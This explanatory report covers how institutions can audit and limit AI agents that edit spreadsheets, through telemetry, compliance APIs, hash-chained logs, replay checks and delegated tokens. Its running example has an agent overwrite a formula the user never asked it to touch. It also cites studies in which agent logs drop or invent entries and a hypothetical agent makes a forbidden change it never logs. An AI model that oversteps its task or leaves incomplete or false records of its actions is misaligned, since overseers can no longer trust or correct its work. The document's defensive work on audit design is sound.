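The `agent.query` record holds the prompt. Each `agent.stream` record describes one call to the model. Under it, `agent.tool_execution` records Claude's instructions to a tool, the output, and whether the tool succeeded. All records in the tree share a trace identifier, so an auditor can follow the request down to the script that wrote 928,800. The add-in also records any shortening of a long conversation. A file that the user uploads gets its own record outside the tree, which the auditor has to match by session and time.

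This is strong evidence of the agent's instructions, but it doesn't record what the cells contained before and after the edit. The old formula in F17 appears only if the agent read the cell before changing it and the tool's output included the formula.

According to Anthropic, the add-in also cuts off each recorded prompt, tool input and tool output at 4,000 characters by default. If a script wrote a separate formula for each of the council's 400 employees, at 70 characters a line, the record would break off in the 58th line and omit the 342 formulas after it. The same script written as a loop would fit easily.

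An administrator can raise the limit to 32,000 characters, enough for all 28,000 in this script. But some storage systems reject long entries, in which case the institution loses the whole record rather than just the end. Anyone who changes the setting should run a long script and check that its record arrives.

The standard set-up also leaves out Claude's replies, the multiple-choice questions it asks and the user's answers. Suppose the agent asked Okafor whether to fix clinic C-113's budget at the new figure, and she chose yes. An auditor reading the telemetry would see the script but not the question or her answer, and might wrongly conclude that the agent acted on its own. For the same reason, the auditor couldn't tell from the telemetry which summary Meyer read before signing off.

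The source of a figure can also be hard to identify. If Claude fetches figures through a connector (a link to an outside data service), the telemetry records the generic label `mcp_tool` instead of the connector's name. The tool's input and output may still show where a figure came from.

### Missing names

The telemetry includes users' email addresses and account identifiers when they sign in with a Claude Enterprise account. It normally includes no Claude user identity when an organisation connects through a cloud provider or a gateway, except in deployments whose members sign in through Anthropic's Enterprise Admin Console.

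An administrator can fill the gap by configuring the add-in to attach a label identifying the user to every record. Alternatively, an investigator can take the request identifier from the telemetry and look for it in the gateway's or cloud provider's log. This works only if that log stores the identifier and distinguishes between users. If the whole finance team shares one access token, the investigator will learn only that someone in finance made the request. Setting up the labels in advance is much safer, because nobody can add them to old records.

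The export can also fail without the user noticing. If the collecting server's address has certain faults, such as a missing "https://", the add-in sends no traces or logs. The only warning appears in the browser's developer console, which few spreadsheet users open. An administrator therefore needs to check that records are arriving, even after the export has been configured.

### The approval field

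Each tool record has a field named `tool.accept_decision`. Despite the name, it shows whether the add-in required approval when the tool started, not what the user decided. It has three possible values:

| Value | Meaning when the tool starts | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| `manual` | The add-in requires approval first | How closely the user looked at the edit |
| `auto_accept` | The add-in requires no approval | Whether it asked for approval later in the run |
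| `deferred` | The tool can start without approval, and some tools may ask later | Whether the user ever saw a request |

Scripts usually get the third value, `deferred`. In a mode where Claude must ask before editing, a script starts running and pauses for approval when it reaches a change to the workbook. In a mode that accepts all edits, the script makes the change without asking. Anthropic records both runs as `deferred`, so if the script behind F17 succeeded, you can't tell from the field whether Okafor approved the change or never saw a request.

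Refusals are easier to find because, when a user declines an edit, the record usually shows that the tool failed and gives `user_rejected` as the reason. The add-in records a tool's input as soon as the tool starts, so the log can contain edits that never reached the workbook. An auditor who reads only the inputs would count those edits as changes.

Searching for `auto_accept` is not a reliable way to find edits that nobody approved, because in the two modes just described it misses every script. Anthropic advises searching for the script tool by name instead. Even a complete search would cover only the person using the add-in. Meyer's sign-off at 11:05 happened outside the add-in, so the department has to record it elsewhere.

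### Anthropic's changing position on audit logs

Anthropic changed what it offers institutions several times in 2026. In March, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Excel*, the add-in's activity did not appear in Enterprise customers' audit logs or in the Compliance API, which compliance staff use to retrieve records of how people use Claude. By June, Enterprise customers could export telemetry, but according to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, the add-in's activity was still missing from both the audit logs and the API. Customers on other plans had no way to audit the add-in's activity.

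By October, Anthropic had added Excel sessions to the Compliance API as a public beta. The 3 December version of its documentation no longer calls this a beta, but still says that activity in the add-in "is not included in Enterprise audit logs". An administrator who searches only those logs for Okafor's session will find nothing, even though the API may hold a transcript.

Old descriptions still circulate. In *Inside Claude Office Addins*, the security company Pluto Security quoted the earlier exclusion and concluded that Claude Enterprise administrators couldn't see this activity. That conclusion is now out of date for customers who have enabled the API. Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* promised that with telemetry security teams would "see exactly what Claude does across every app". That claim is too strong, given the missing replies and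 cut-off scripts.

The transcripts fill several gaps in the telemetry. They contain the user's prompts, Claude's replies, its tool calls and the text of the results, and they identify the user and the model. They also cover Anthropic's add-in for Google Sheets, although sessions last active on or before 5 October 2026 may not show which app they came from. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* gives a default retention period of six years, or any finite period the customer has set for its conversations. The transcript remains even if a user deletes the conversation in the add-in.

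The API also shortens long tool inputs and results to 10,000 bytes by default, but a request can raise this limit to about a mebibyte, roughly a million characters of plain English text. The longer text remains on Anthropic's servers. With telemetry, the add-in cuts the text before sending it, so the institution never receives the rest.

Some of the institutions with the greatest need for a record can't get these transcripts. If a customer has turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, the API returns no Excel sessions. A hospital with these settings would have to rely on telemetry or other logs. The API also omits sessions under a zero-data-retention agreement and sessions without a Claude Enterprise sign-in. Sessions are captured only once the customer has enabled the API, so a department that turns it on after an incident can't recover the session that caused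 it.

A transcript shows what Claude received and returned, but not everything that happened on the user's computer. It can show that Claude issued a script to overwrite cell F17 and that the tool reported success. The workbook's history is better evidence that the cell changed and that the change was still there when someone saved the file.

According to Anthropic's page for the add-in, Anthropic normally deletes inputs and outputs from its servers within 30 days, with exceptions, and the add-in doesn't follow a customer's retention settings. The transcripts are presumably one of the exceptions. A department that depends on the six-year period should ask Anthropic to confirm it in writing.

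### The ChatGPT add-in

OpenAI also has a Compliance API, which includes prompts and responses from its Excel and Google Sheets add-ins. The add-ins store data locally, where users can download or delete it, and OpenAI may keep some logs for 30 days for safety. Spreadsheet conversations are separate from a user's main ChatGPT history, so an investigator who checks only that history would miss them.

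A prompt and a response aren't a change record, because the response is only the model's description of its edits. OpenAI's help page for the add-ins doesn't specify whether the API also returns each change to a cell, with the old and new formulas. An institution can find out by asking ChatGPT to replace a formula in a test workbook and then retrieving the session through the API.

### Microsoft Purview

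Microsoft Purview is a set of compliance tools that includes a central audit log for an organisation's Microsoft services. When auditing is on, the log automatically records every Copilot interaction. Microsoft says each record includes the user, the time, the app where the conversation took place and the files that Copilot accessed. For each file, the record can show whether Copilot read, created or modified it, and whether it had a sensitivity label. The record can also show that Copilot searched the web, which helps an auditor find out where a figure came from.

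The event also has fields for the model's name, version and provider, which the label in Excel appears to lack.

Purview's Copilot event identifies the files involved but not the cells. It could show that Copilot modified the clinic workbook at 10:42, but a correct change to B4 and an unwanted one to F17 would look the same. The event also contains identifiers for the prompt and the response, but Microsoft stores their text separately, and an investigator needs additional search rights to read it. Records from before mid-August 2025 may also have gaps. A security researcher found that Copilot could read a file without leaving a record of the access in the log, and Microsoft then fixed the fault.

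AI tools from other companies are harder to log. Purview can record interactions with some non-Microsoft AI apps, but this is off by default, costs extra and keeps records for 180 days. According to Pluto Security, the Claude add-in sends conversations to Anthropic without going through Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft's audit logs don't capture them on their own. But Cloud Wars reported that Purview can import Claude Enterprise activity through Anthropic's Compliance API. An institution that sets this up should check that the imported records include Excel sessions as well as ordinary Claude chats, because otherwise its central log won't show the add-in's spreadsheet edits.

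### The logs side by side

The table compares the logs in their usual set-up. A dash marks a point that an institution should test or ask the vendor about.

| Log | User | AI label | Prompt | Old value | Formula | Approval | Retention | Who can clear or disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel Show Changes | Yes | Copilot only | No | Usually, but add-in edits may lack it | Yes, with the same gap | No | Up to 365 days | Users can reset it; replacing the file can empty it |
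| Excel Version History | For each version | No | No | In an earlier copy | In an earlier copy | No | Depends on storage settings | People who can delete versions |
| Google Sheets edit and version history | Yes | – | No | Yes | Yes | No | Google may merge old versions | A new copy starts without it |
| Gemini administrator log | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | About six months | – |
| Claude Log sheet | No | Yes | Summary | If the summary mentions it | If the summary mentions it | No | Until somebody deletes it | Anyone who can edit the workbook; off by default |
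| Claude telemetry | With a Claude sign-in | Yes | Yes, up to the limit | If Claude read it | If Claude read or wrote it | Whether the add-in required it at the start | The institution decides | Administrators |
| Claude transcripts | Yes | Yes | Yes | If Claude read it | If Claude read or wrote it | – | Six years by default | Administrators, through API and retention settings |
| ChatGPT Compliance API | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
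| DataSnipper log sheet | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Stays in the workbook | Each user, unless the organisation prevents it |
| Purview Copilot event | Yes | Yes | Identifier only | No | No | No | 180 days on the standard plan | Administrators can turn auditing off |

The old formula is most likely in the workbook's history, while the prompt is in the AI tool's log. The two records share no task identifier, so an auditor has to match them by user, workbook and time. Suppose Okafor used Anthropic's add-in and also made a few corrections by hand that morning. Show Changes would probably list all the edits under her name, with no AI label. If the telemetry includes the line of the script that wrote to F17, the auditor can attribute that edit to the agent. If the telemetry was cut off before that line and no transcript exists, the auditor can't tell whether Okafor or the agent entered the constant.

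## Keeping the record complete and hard to alter

The records that would show whether Okafor or the agent entered the constant in F17 may be missing, shortened or altered. Claude's log sheet is the easiest to change, because anyone who can edit the workbook can edit it. That includes the agent, which might delete the tab if a user asks it to tidy up the file. The log can also lose entries if Meyer restores version 41 to recover the lost formula, because this reverts the log sheet too and removes the rows about the faulty edit.

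### Who writes the log

A log in a separate store, such as Anthropic's telemetry, avoids these problems. Microsoft requires developers who join its Agent 365 programme to build similar telemetry, which feeds Purview, into their agents. Okafor can't change those entries by editing the workbook. But the software that runs the agent still writes the log, so a fault in that software can leave a gap that nobody notices.

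In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. One of them, the coding agent SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved no record of either the reply or the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the saved records looked complete.

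A stronger arrangement puts an editing service between the agent and the workbook. The agent has no permission to write to the file, so it sends each edit to the service. The service reads the cell's old contents, makes the edit, and writes the log entry with credentials the agent doesn't have. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a similar case with email. An agent's log lists three messages, but the mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, lists four.

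An editing service can keep a complete record only if every edit to the file goes through it. In one set of tests, Dai and colleagues confined each agent to a network whose only exit led through the logging software. An institution could do something similar for an agent that edits cloud workbooks through Microsoft's or Google's interface. An add-in is harder to control because it works inside the user's own copy of Excel, where the user can also type. A department that uses add-ins will probably have to store their telemetry separately and check it against the workbook.

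### Hash chains

The people who run a separate store can still change what is in it. A tamper-evident log allows a reader to detect such changes, usually with a hash chain. Each entry stores a hash that the logging software calculates from the entry's own record and the previous entry's hash:

`h(i) = H(h(i-1), record(i))`

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is normally written as 64 characters. The department's log of the inflation task might have three entries, with invented four-character hashes:

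| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent set Assumptions!B4 to 3.2% | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent replaced the formula in F17 with 928,800 | 7c1e | b290 |
| 3 | Meyer approved task T-388 | b290 | 4fd8 |

If somebody changes "Agent" to "Okafor" in entry 2, an auditor who recalculates the hash from 7c1e and the altered record gets e35a instead of b290. If that person also replaces the stored b290 with e35a, entry 2 passes the test but entry 3 fails, because entry 3's hash depends on b290. Deleting entry 2 also makes entry 3 fail.

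Nakrani tested this in AuditWeave by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting entries in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every change. The result follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works. Recording an entry took about 22 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes. Ojewale and colleagues also built a hash-chained log, with a checker that reports the first mismatch, but they published no measurements of its speed or accuracy.

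A chain does not protect its last entry. If somebody removes entry 3, Meyer's approval is lost, but entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. A plain chain exposed both kinds of change at nine positions but missed both at the last entry, because there is no later entry to check it against.

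### Lodging a hash with an outsider

An administrator who can rewrite the whole log can defeat the chain. After changing entry 2, the administrator recalculates its hash as e35a, then uses that to recalculate entry 3's hash as 91c7. Every link is valid again. At the speeds Nakrani measured, rebuilding 100,000 entries would take about four seconds.

A secret key limits who can rebuild the hash chain after changing an entry. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* describes a 2026 design in which calculating a valid hash requires the key. Its software detected all 500 tampering attempts, including some where the attacker forged an entry and repaired the link to the next one. But an administrator who holds the key can still rebuild the chain.

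The remedy is to give the latest hash to somebody the administrator doesn't control. Suppose the department sends 4fd8, the hash of entry 3, to its external auditor that evening. Entry 3 should keep that hash as the log grows. If the auditor later finds 91c7 there, somebody has altered entry 3 or an earlier one. The auditor can compare the hashes without seeing any prompts or budget figures.

The method works only if someone compares the hashes, and it can't detect changes an administrator makes to the log before the evening message. If the department considers that risk serious, it should send hashes more often. It also needs a separate backup of the log, because a mismatch doesn't reveal the original text.

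The outsider could also be a public log or a timestamping service, which signs a statement that a hash existed at a certain time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run within the organisation's own trust domain still requires readers to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish hashes on a blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 for 100,000 entries. They see this as useful mainly when parties in a dispute haven't agreed on a trusted intermediary. For internal audit, they think a hash chain in storage that prevents overwriting is enough.

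An AI vendor's records can serve as another outside copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's copies of 708 calls and found that each one matched their own log byte for byte. A department with access to Anthropic's transcripts could make a similar comparison.

### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

An auditor may need only the F17 entry from a log of a million, and the department may not want to hand over everyone else's prompts. A Merkle tree lets the department prove that the entry belongs to the log without disclosing the other entries.

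In a log of four entries, for example, the software hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It combines a and b into P, c and d into Q, and then P and Q into a root hash, R, which the department gives to the auditor. To prove later that entry 2 is in the log, the department supplies the entry, a and Q. The auditor calculates b from the entry, P from a and b, and R from P and Q. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, the entry belongs to that log and nobody has changed it since the auditor received the root.

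Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. However, a valid proof for one entry doesn't show that the department has disclosed every entry about F17.

### Edits that nobody logged

Neither a chain nor a tree can reveal an edit that never entered the log. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In both, an agent makes two permitted changes and logs them, but in the second it also makes a forbidden change and doesn't log it. The logs are identical, so no test of the log alone can distinguish the histories. Signatures and lodged hashes don't help, because they cover the same entries.

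Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving the coding tool aider a hash-chained record and making it write false entries. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The chain passed as valid in all 28 runs.

Careful reading doesn't reliably detect alterations either. When the researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% of the altered copies but also wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people identified 37% of the altered copies. Newer models may do better, but they would still have nothing to compare the record with.

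Comparing the agent's record with a separate log worked much better. The researchers' logging software ran outside the agent and recorded its exchanges with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. The researchers then looked for events missing from the agent's record and events that appeared only there. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests covered short coding tasks, so these rates may not apply to spreadsheets.

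### The replay check

In a spreadsheet, the saved workbook can serve as the separate record. If the log is complete, applying its changes to the old version should produce the new one. To check the inflation task, the department would:

1. Open a copy of version 41, the last version saved before the task.
2. Collect the logged direct changes up to version 42 in order, including inserted rows and sorts, and leave out edits that the user declined.
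3. Apply them with ordinary code, confirming before each edit that the cell holds the old contents given in the log.
4. Recalculate the workbook.
5. Compare every cell's formula or constant, and every result, with version 42.
6. Treat each unexplained difference as an unlogged edit until somebody accounts for it.

If the log contains the change to B4 but not the one to F17, F17 still holds its formula after the replay, which gives 928,800, while in version 42 it holds the constant 928,800. Every value in the two workbooks matches, but the comparison of contents flags F17.

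The check needs only a log of cell changes, since it tests the record, not the agent's judgement. It shouldn't rerun the model on the task, because the model might make different edits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends separating the predictable steps of a replay from the unpredictable ones.

Step 3 checks the old contents because a later edit can cover an earlier one. If the agent writes 950,000 in F17 without a log entry and then logs the change to 928,800, the final workbook looks right. But the log lists 950,000 as the old contents, while the replayed cell still holds its formula, and this mismatch reveals the missing entry. An unlogged edit that the agent fully reverses before the next save leaves no trace, so the department should save a version immediately before and after each task. It should also put a hash of each saved file in the log, or an administrator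 could replace version 42 with a file that fits the log.

An unexplained difference doesn't show who made the edit. In Zhao's email example, the agent may have sent the fourth message outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would leave the case undecided and name the missing record that could settle it. The department should do the same with F17 instead of blaming the agent by default.

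Similar checks already exist for other kinds of files. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an AI research assistant that compares the working folder before and after a script runs, because the command alone doesn't show what the script did. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) presents a document history viewer that labels any change that no recorded request explains.

Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, built a check that rereads the original instrument files and compares them with the stored numbers. Of the 26 numbers they examined that people had entered by hand before the redesign, 13 matched the files, four differed and nine had no counterpart. After the redesign, two studies recorded by AI agents showed no differences. None of these projects tested a full replay of a budget workbook.

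### When an honest workbook fails the check

Some differences have innocent causes. Volatile functions such as `TODAY()` and `RAND()` can give a new result at each recalculation, and the results of every formula that depends on them may change too. The department can temporarily replace the volatile cells' results with the ones saved in version 42 and recalculate the rest. It should still compare the volatile formulas themselves, so that nobody can hide an edit in them.

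The record needs a saved copy of any external data the workbook uses. Suppose the cost per visit comes from a linked price list and rises from $45.00 to $45.20 between the two versions. At 3.2% inflation, the budget for a clinic with 20,000 visits rises by $4,128 without any edit to the workbook. If the department saved the prices used for version 42, the replay can reproduce the increase. Otherwise, reviewers can't tell whether a price change or a fault caused it.

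The software version matters for the same reason. Penkov and Shen found a stored hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the current software read 8.97 from the file. Because the notebook hadn't recorded the software version, they couldn't tell from its database whether the file, the method or the selected measurement had changed. A department can accept a difference of less than a cent in a result, since processors may round differently, but it should accept no difference in a formula.

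If a colleague changes the expected visits in D20 while the agent is working, the agent's log won't contain that edit, so the replay also needs the human edits from the workbook's history. When two people or programs change the same cell within a second, their clocks may not show which edit came first, so the log should use the order in which the cloud service accepted the edits, if the service provides it. Anthropic's add-in counts colliding cell edits in Excel but doesn't send the count to customers' servers.

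The simplest solution is to keep other people out of the workbook during the task or let the agent work on a copy, though both are inconvenient in the last week of a budget round. Before relying on the check, the department should run it on several weeks of its own workbooks to see how many harmless differences it flags.

### Checks that can fail

A replay that reports no differences may be correct, or the comparison may be broken. *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) reports a fault of this kind in a system that answers questions about company accounts. The system links each piece of evidence to a page, a filing and a company. Its audit counted failed links as well as successful ones, and the first run found failures. Some links shared one field for the source's identifier, which later records could overwrite, so a link could lead to a real page while its identifier belonged to different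 evidence.

A test that checked only whether each link led somewhere would have found no errors. After the repair, all 426 pieces of evidence selected for 145 questions passed. Lunyakin argues that an audit must be able to find errors as well as confirm results.

Dai and colleagues tested their check by comparing 199 unaltered records with logs from the wrong runs, and it flagged every one. The department can similarly test its replay by overwriting a formula in a test workbook, deleting the log entry for that change and confirming that the replay flags the cell.

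The three 2026 designs closest to an institution's needs differ in how much their developers have tested:

| Work | Tested | Built but not measured | Only proposed or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | – | Event capture, hash chain, checker and approval entries | Signatures, outside timestamps and links between organisations' logs |
| Nakrani | Speed and detection of altered entries | Sign-off entries | Lodging hashes outside, Merkle roots and signed approvals |
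| Lunyakin | Source links and repeated retrieval on public company filings | – | Validation by experts, planning data and trials with finance staff |

Lunyakin's system cited the correct sources somewhat more reliably than a keyword search, but its answers were no more accurate. The check on its search paths confirms only that the system recorded a path and does not independently rebuild it. None of the three works tested whether a better audit trail helps an auditor find a spreadsheet error.

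### Shortened entries and retention

A shortened entry can pass every hash check, because the software calculates the hash from the shortened text. Anthropic's add-in marks shortened text with "[truncated]", so an administrator can search for affected entries every night. A better design stores the full script separately and puts the script's length and hash in the log. If the script is lost, the replay check can still work from the individual cell changes.

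Numbering the entries helps the collecting server recover lost ones. If it receives entries 51 and 53, it can request 52. But if the add-in never sends anything, there are no numbers to compare, so the department also needs the replay.

The log and the workbook versions it refers to must be kept for the same period. Auditors can't replay a six-year-old log if the storage system deleted the workbook versions after one year, even if the hash chain is intact. Retention periods vary by product and by law, so the department should plan around the longest period for which it may have to explain a figure. When it deletes old entries, it can keep the hash of the last deleted entry as the starting point for the remaining chain.

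### Prompts and personal data

A detailed log can become a second collection of the institution's most sensitive data. If an agent reads a payroll sheet, for example, the salaries may end up in Anthropic's telemetry, and someone with no access to the workbook might find them in the log. In Outlook, the telemetry can include the names and email addresses of people other than the user.

Developers can reduce this risk by recording less. Telemetry for Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, omits prompts, replies and tool inputs by default, according to the company's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a general log hold hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records that fewer people can access. They also warn institutions against using audit logs as an excuse to monitor workers, and recommend logging access to the logs. Their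 software leaves confidentiality to the institution that uses it.

A hash doesn't always conceal the original data. Anyone could hash every whole-dollar salary up to a million and look for a match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, provided the department keeps that value secret.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's contents with a separate key. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and can still use the hashes to check that nobody has altered the contents. The department can later make a batch of entries unreadable without breaking the chain by destroying the key material used to derive their keys. Whether this meets a legal duty to erase personal data depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining fields reveal.

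For the clinic budget, the department could keep the cell changes, times, identifiers and approvals for the full period. It could put prompts in an encrypted store that fewer people can read. It could keep copies of the data the agent read for a much shorter time, since the saved workbook usually contains the same figures. Deleting prompts early is a harder choice, because without Okafor's prompt an auditor could still see that the agent replaced the formula in F17, but not whether she had asked it to.

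## Limiting what an AI system may change

Nobody would have to investigate F17 if the agent had been unable to write to it. Okafor asked only for a change to B4, but the agent had her permissions, so it could also overwrite a clinic's formula.

### The user's access or its own

An institution can give an agent access in two ways. With delegated access, the agent can edit any file the user can edit, so if Okafor can edit 30 workbooks, a mistake could affect any of them. Alternatively, the department can create a separate account for the agent and let it edit only the clinic budget, which limits the mistake to that workbook.

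Giving an agent its own account can also keep it out of files that its user is allowed to open. In Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud unpacks governance challenges of AI agents*, a Google Cloud executive gives the example of an agent that can read one secret document for a task but can't open top-secret files that its human manager is cleared to see.

The choice also affects attribution. The workbook's history may show only Okafor's name if the agent uses delegated access. If the agent has a separate account, the history shows the agent's name, but an auditor then has to look elsewhere to find out who asked for the edit.

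A separate account can even increase the risk. Suppose a trainee may read the clinic budget but not edit it. If the agent can edit the budget and takes requests from anyone in the department, the trainee can change B4 by asking the agent to do it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the software has to check both parties' permissions before each edit:

`permitted edits = edits the requester may make ∩ edits the agent may make`

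The symbol ∩ means "in both sets". For Okafor and an agent restricted to the clinic budget, the result is the clinic budget, while for the trainee it is nothing.

### A token that names both

To check both the person and the agent, the software must identify them. Programs usually prove identity with an access token, a digital pass that a sign-in server issues and other services check. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to identify a person and an agent in the same token. The standard is part of OAuth, a widely used family of rules for letting one program act for a user of another.

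In the clinic example, the exchange would work like this:

1. Okafor signs in, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies her.
2. The software sends the sign-in server her token (the subject token) and its own (the actor token), and names the service and the permissions it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens against its policy and issues a new one, which may carry fewer permissions than Okafor has.
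4. The agent presents the new token to the editing service with each edit.

The new token might contain these fields, with invented names:

```
{
  "iss": "https://signin.health.example",
  "aud": "https://edits.health.example",
  "exp": 1794825900,
  "scope": "clinic-budget.assumptions.write",
  "sub": "r.okafor@health.example",
  "act": { "sub": "budget-agent" }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies Okafor as the person the agent is working for, and `act` identifies the agent. The `scope` field limits the token to the budget's assumptions, and `exp` makes it expire at 10:45 that morning. The editing service can copy Okafor's name and the agent's into the change record. The standard leaves the meaning of each scope to the service that receives the token, so the department would have to build a service that can interpret this one.

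If the software leaves out the actor token, the new token names only Okafor. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the receiving service can't tell the agent from the user. They reserve "delegation" for tokens that keep the two identities separate. Both arrangements give the agent access through Okafor, but only delegation supports attribution.

A token can also record a chain of agents. If a planning agent hands the task to a spreadsheet agent, the second agent appears in `act` and the first in another `act` field nested inside it. This helps an auditor reconstruct what happened. But the standard requires services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow an action, so the department can't use the nested field to block a particular planning agent.

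A stolen or misused token works until it expires, and cancelling Okafor's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend a narrow scope and a short lifetime, which is 60 seconds in one of their examples.

Companies don't yet implement all this in the same way. Auth0's *Agent identity in tokens* describes a sign-in service that follows the pattern above, with the user as subject and the agent in `act`. But *OAuth Actor Profile*, a 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, states that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. The draft was due to expire on 1 November.

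### Agent identities at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft sells agent identities as part of Entra, its sign-in and access service. According to Microsoft's *What are agent identities*, an agent can use its own permissions or those of a person it acts for. Users need a licence for Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7, and some security features cost extra. Microsoft announced in November 2026 that Agent 365 contained more than 50 million agents, as reported in Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). The company didn't say how many edit spreadsheets.

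Microsoft's tokens use different fields from the example above. Microsoft's *Agent token claims* describes three cases:

| How the agent works | Account in `oid` | Agent in `azp` or `appid` | Account type in `idtyp` |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a person | The person | Yes | `user` |
| On its own | The agent | Yes | `app` |
| Through a user account created for it | The agent's user account | Yes | `user` |

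The third case exists because some systems accept only user accounts. A log that records only the account type would make the agent look like a person, which could mislead an auditor. Institutions should therefore also log Microsoft's `xms_act_fct` field, where the value 11 marks the actor as an agent.

When an agent works on its own, the token doesn't identify a requester. Entra can record a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the sponsor is whoever created the agent. The sponsor is a good contact after an incident but may know nothing about the edit.

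Microsoft creates agent identities from shared templates called blueprints, so an administrator can disable every agent of one kind at once. The blueprint also holds the credentials for all of them. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) warns that someone who obtains those credentials may gain control of every agent made from the blueprint. A department with a particularly sensitive budget might therefore give its agent a separate blueprint.

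Microsoft's examples of products with agent identities include agents built in Copilot Studio but not Copilot in Excel. An institution should make a test edit and check the sign-in records before assuming that Copilot or another company's add-in has its own identity.

Google introduced similar controls in August 2026 for Workspace Studio, where users build automated sequences called flows. According to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), a new flow runs under its owner's identity but with only the permissions it needs. A beta feature, on by default, attributes the flow's actions to the flow and shows the owner's details beside it. Audit entries for file edits include the flow's identifier. The changes don't yet apply to older flows, so a budget flow built in the spring may still have all its owner's permissions.

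In late November, Google announced new rules for agents from other companies. From 1 February 2027, these agents must connect to Workspace through Google's agent servers or its command-line tool, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Each must use a dedicated client identifier so that administrators can tell it apart from an ordinary application. Google said its older interfaces dated from a time when "a valid OAuth token implied user intent", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*.

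Google Workspace's audit log will record AI agents' actions and users' approvals, according to Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026). Workspace's rules for agents cover Google Sheets, but it is unclear whether Google will treat a sidebar add-on such as ChatGPT's as an outside agent. Google Cloud has a separate system that gives each agent companies run there a unique cryptographic identifier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

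### From the organisation down to the cell

Giving the agent its own identity helps limit its edits only if the software checks that identity at the level where the limits apply. The department wants to let the agent write to B4 but not F17, so it needs to control access to individual cells. Excel and Google Sheets offer stronger controls over whole files than over individual cells.

An organisation's administrators can decide who gets an AI tool. A Microsoft 365 administrator can assign the ChatGPT add-in to particular users or groups. OpenAI also lets workspace administrators turn it on by role, but one setting covers both Excel and Google Sheets. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) describes a central page where administrators can see AI use in Sheets and other apps and reach the relevant settings. These controls can keep an add-in out of the department's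 accounts, but they don't stop someone from uploading a copy of the budget to an outside service.

File permissions apply to accounts. If an account has only viewing rights to a workbook in SharePoint or Google Drive, the server rejects any edits from that account, whether a person or an agent sends them. This is the most dependable limit in either product. However, an agent with delegated access acts on behalf of a user and can edit whatever files that user can.

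Google can also limit the software itself, through the scopes that a user or administrator grants it. Google's developer documentation lists several that matter for spreadsheets:

| Scope | Access it gives the software |
|---|---|
| `spreadsheets` | Read and edit all the user's spreadsheets |
| `spreadsheets.readonly` | Read all the user's spreadsheets |
| `drive.file` | Read and edit only files that the app created or the user opened with it |
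| `spreadsheets.currentonly` | For an add-on, read and edit only the spreadsheet in which it is running |

An add-on with the last scope can't damage Okafor's other 29 workbooks, even though she can edit them. But none of these scopes can limit an add-on to a single sheet or range. Excel add-in permissions have a similar limitation. Microsoft's developer documentation defines five levels, from "restricted" to "read/write document", and an add-in at the highest level can write anywhere in the open workbook that its user can.

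Sheet protection works differently in the two products. In Excel, a user can lock cells and protect the sheet, with or without a password. This helps prevent accidental changes, but Microsoft says on its support page that worksheet protection "is not intended as a security feature". An add-in can turn protection off if the sheet has no password, and a script that rewrites the file directly can bypass it. Excel's protection also normally applies to everyone who opens the workbook, so it can't restrict Okafor's agent without also restricting Okafor.

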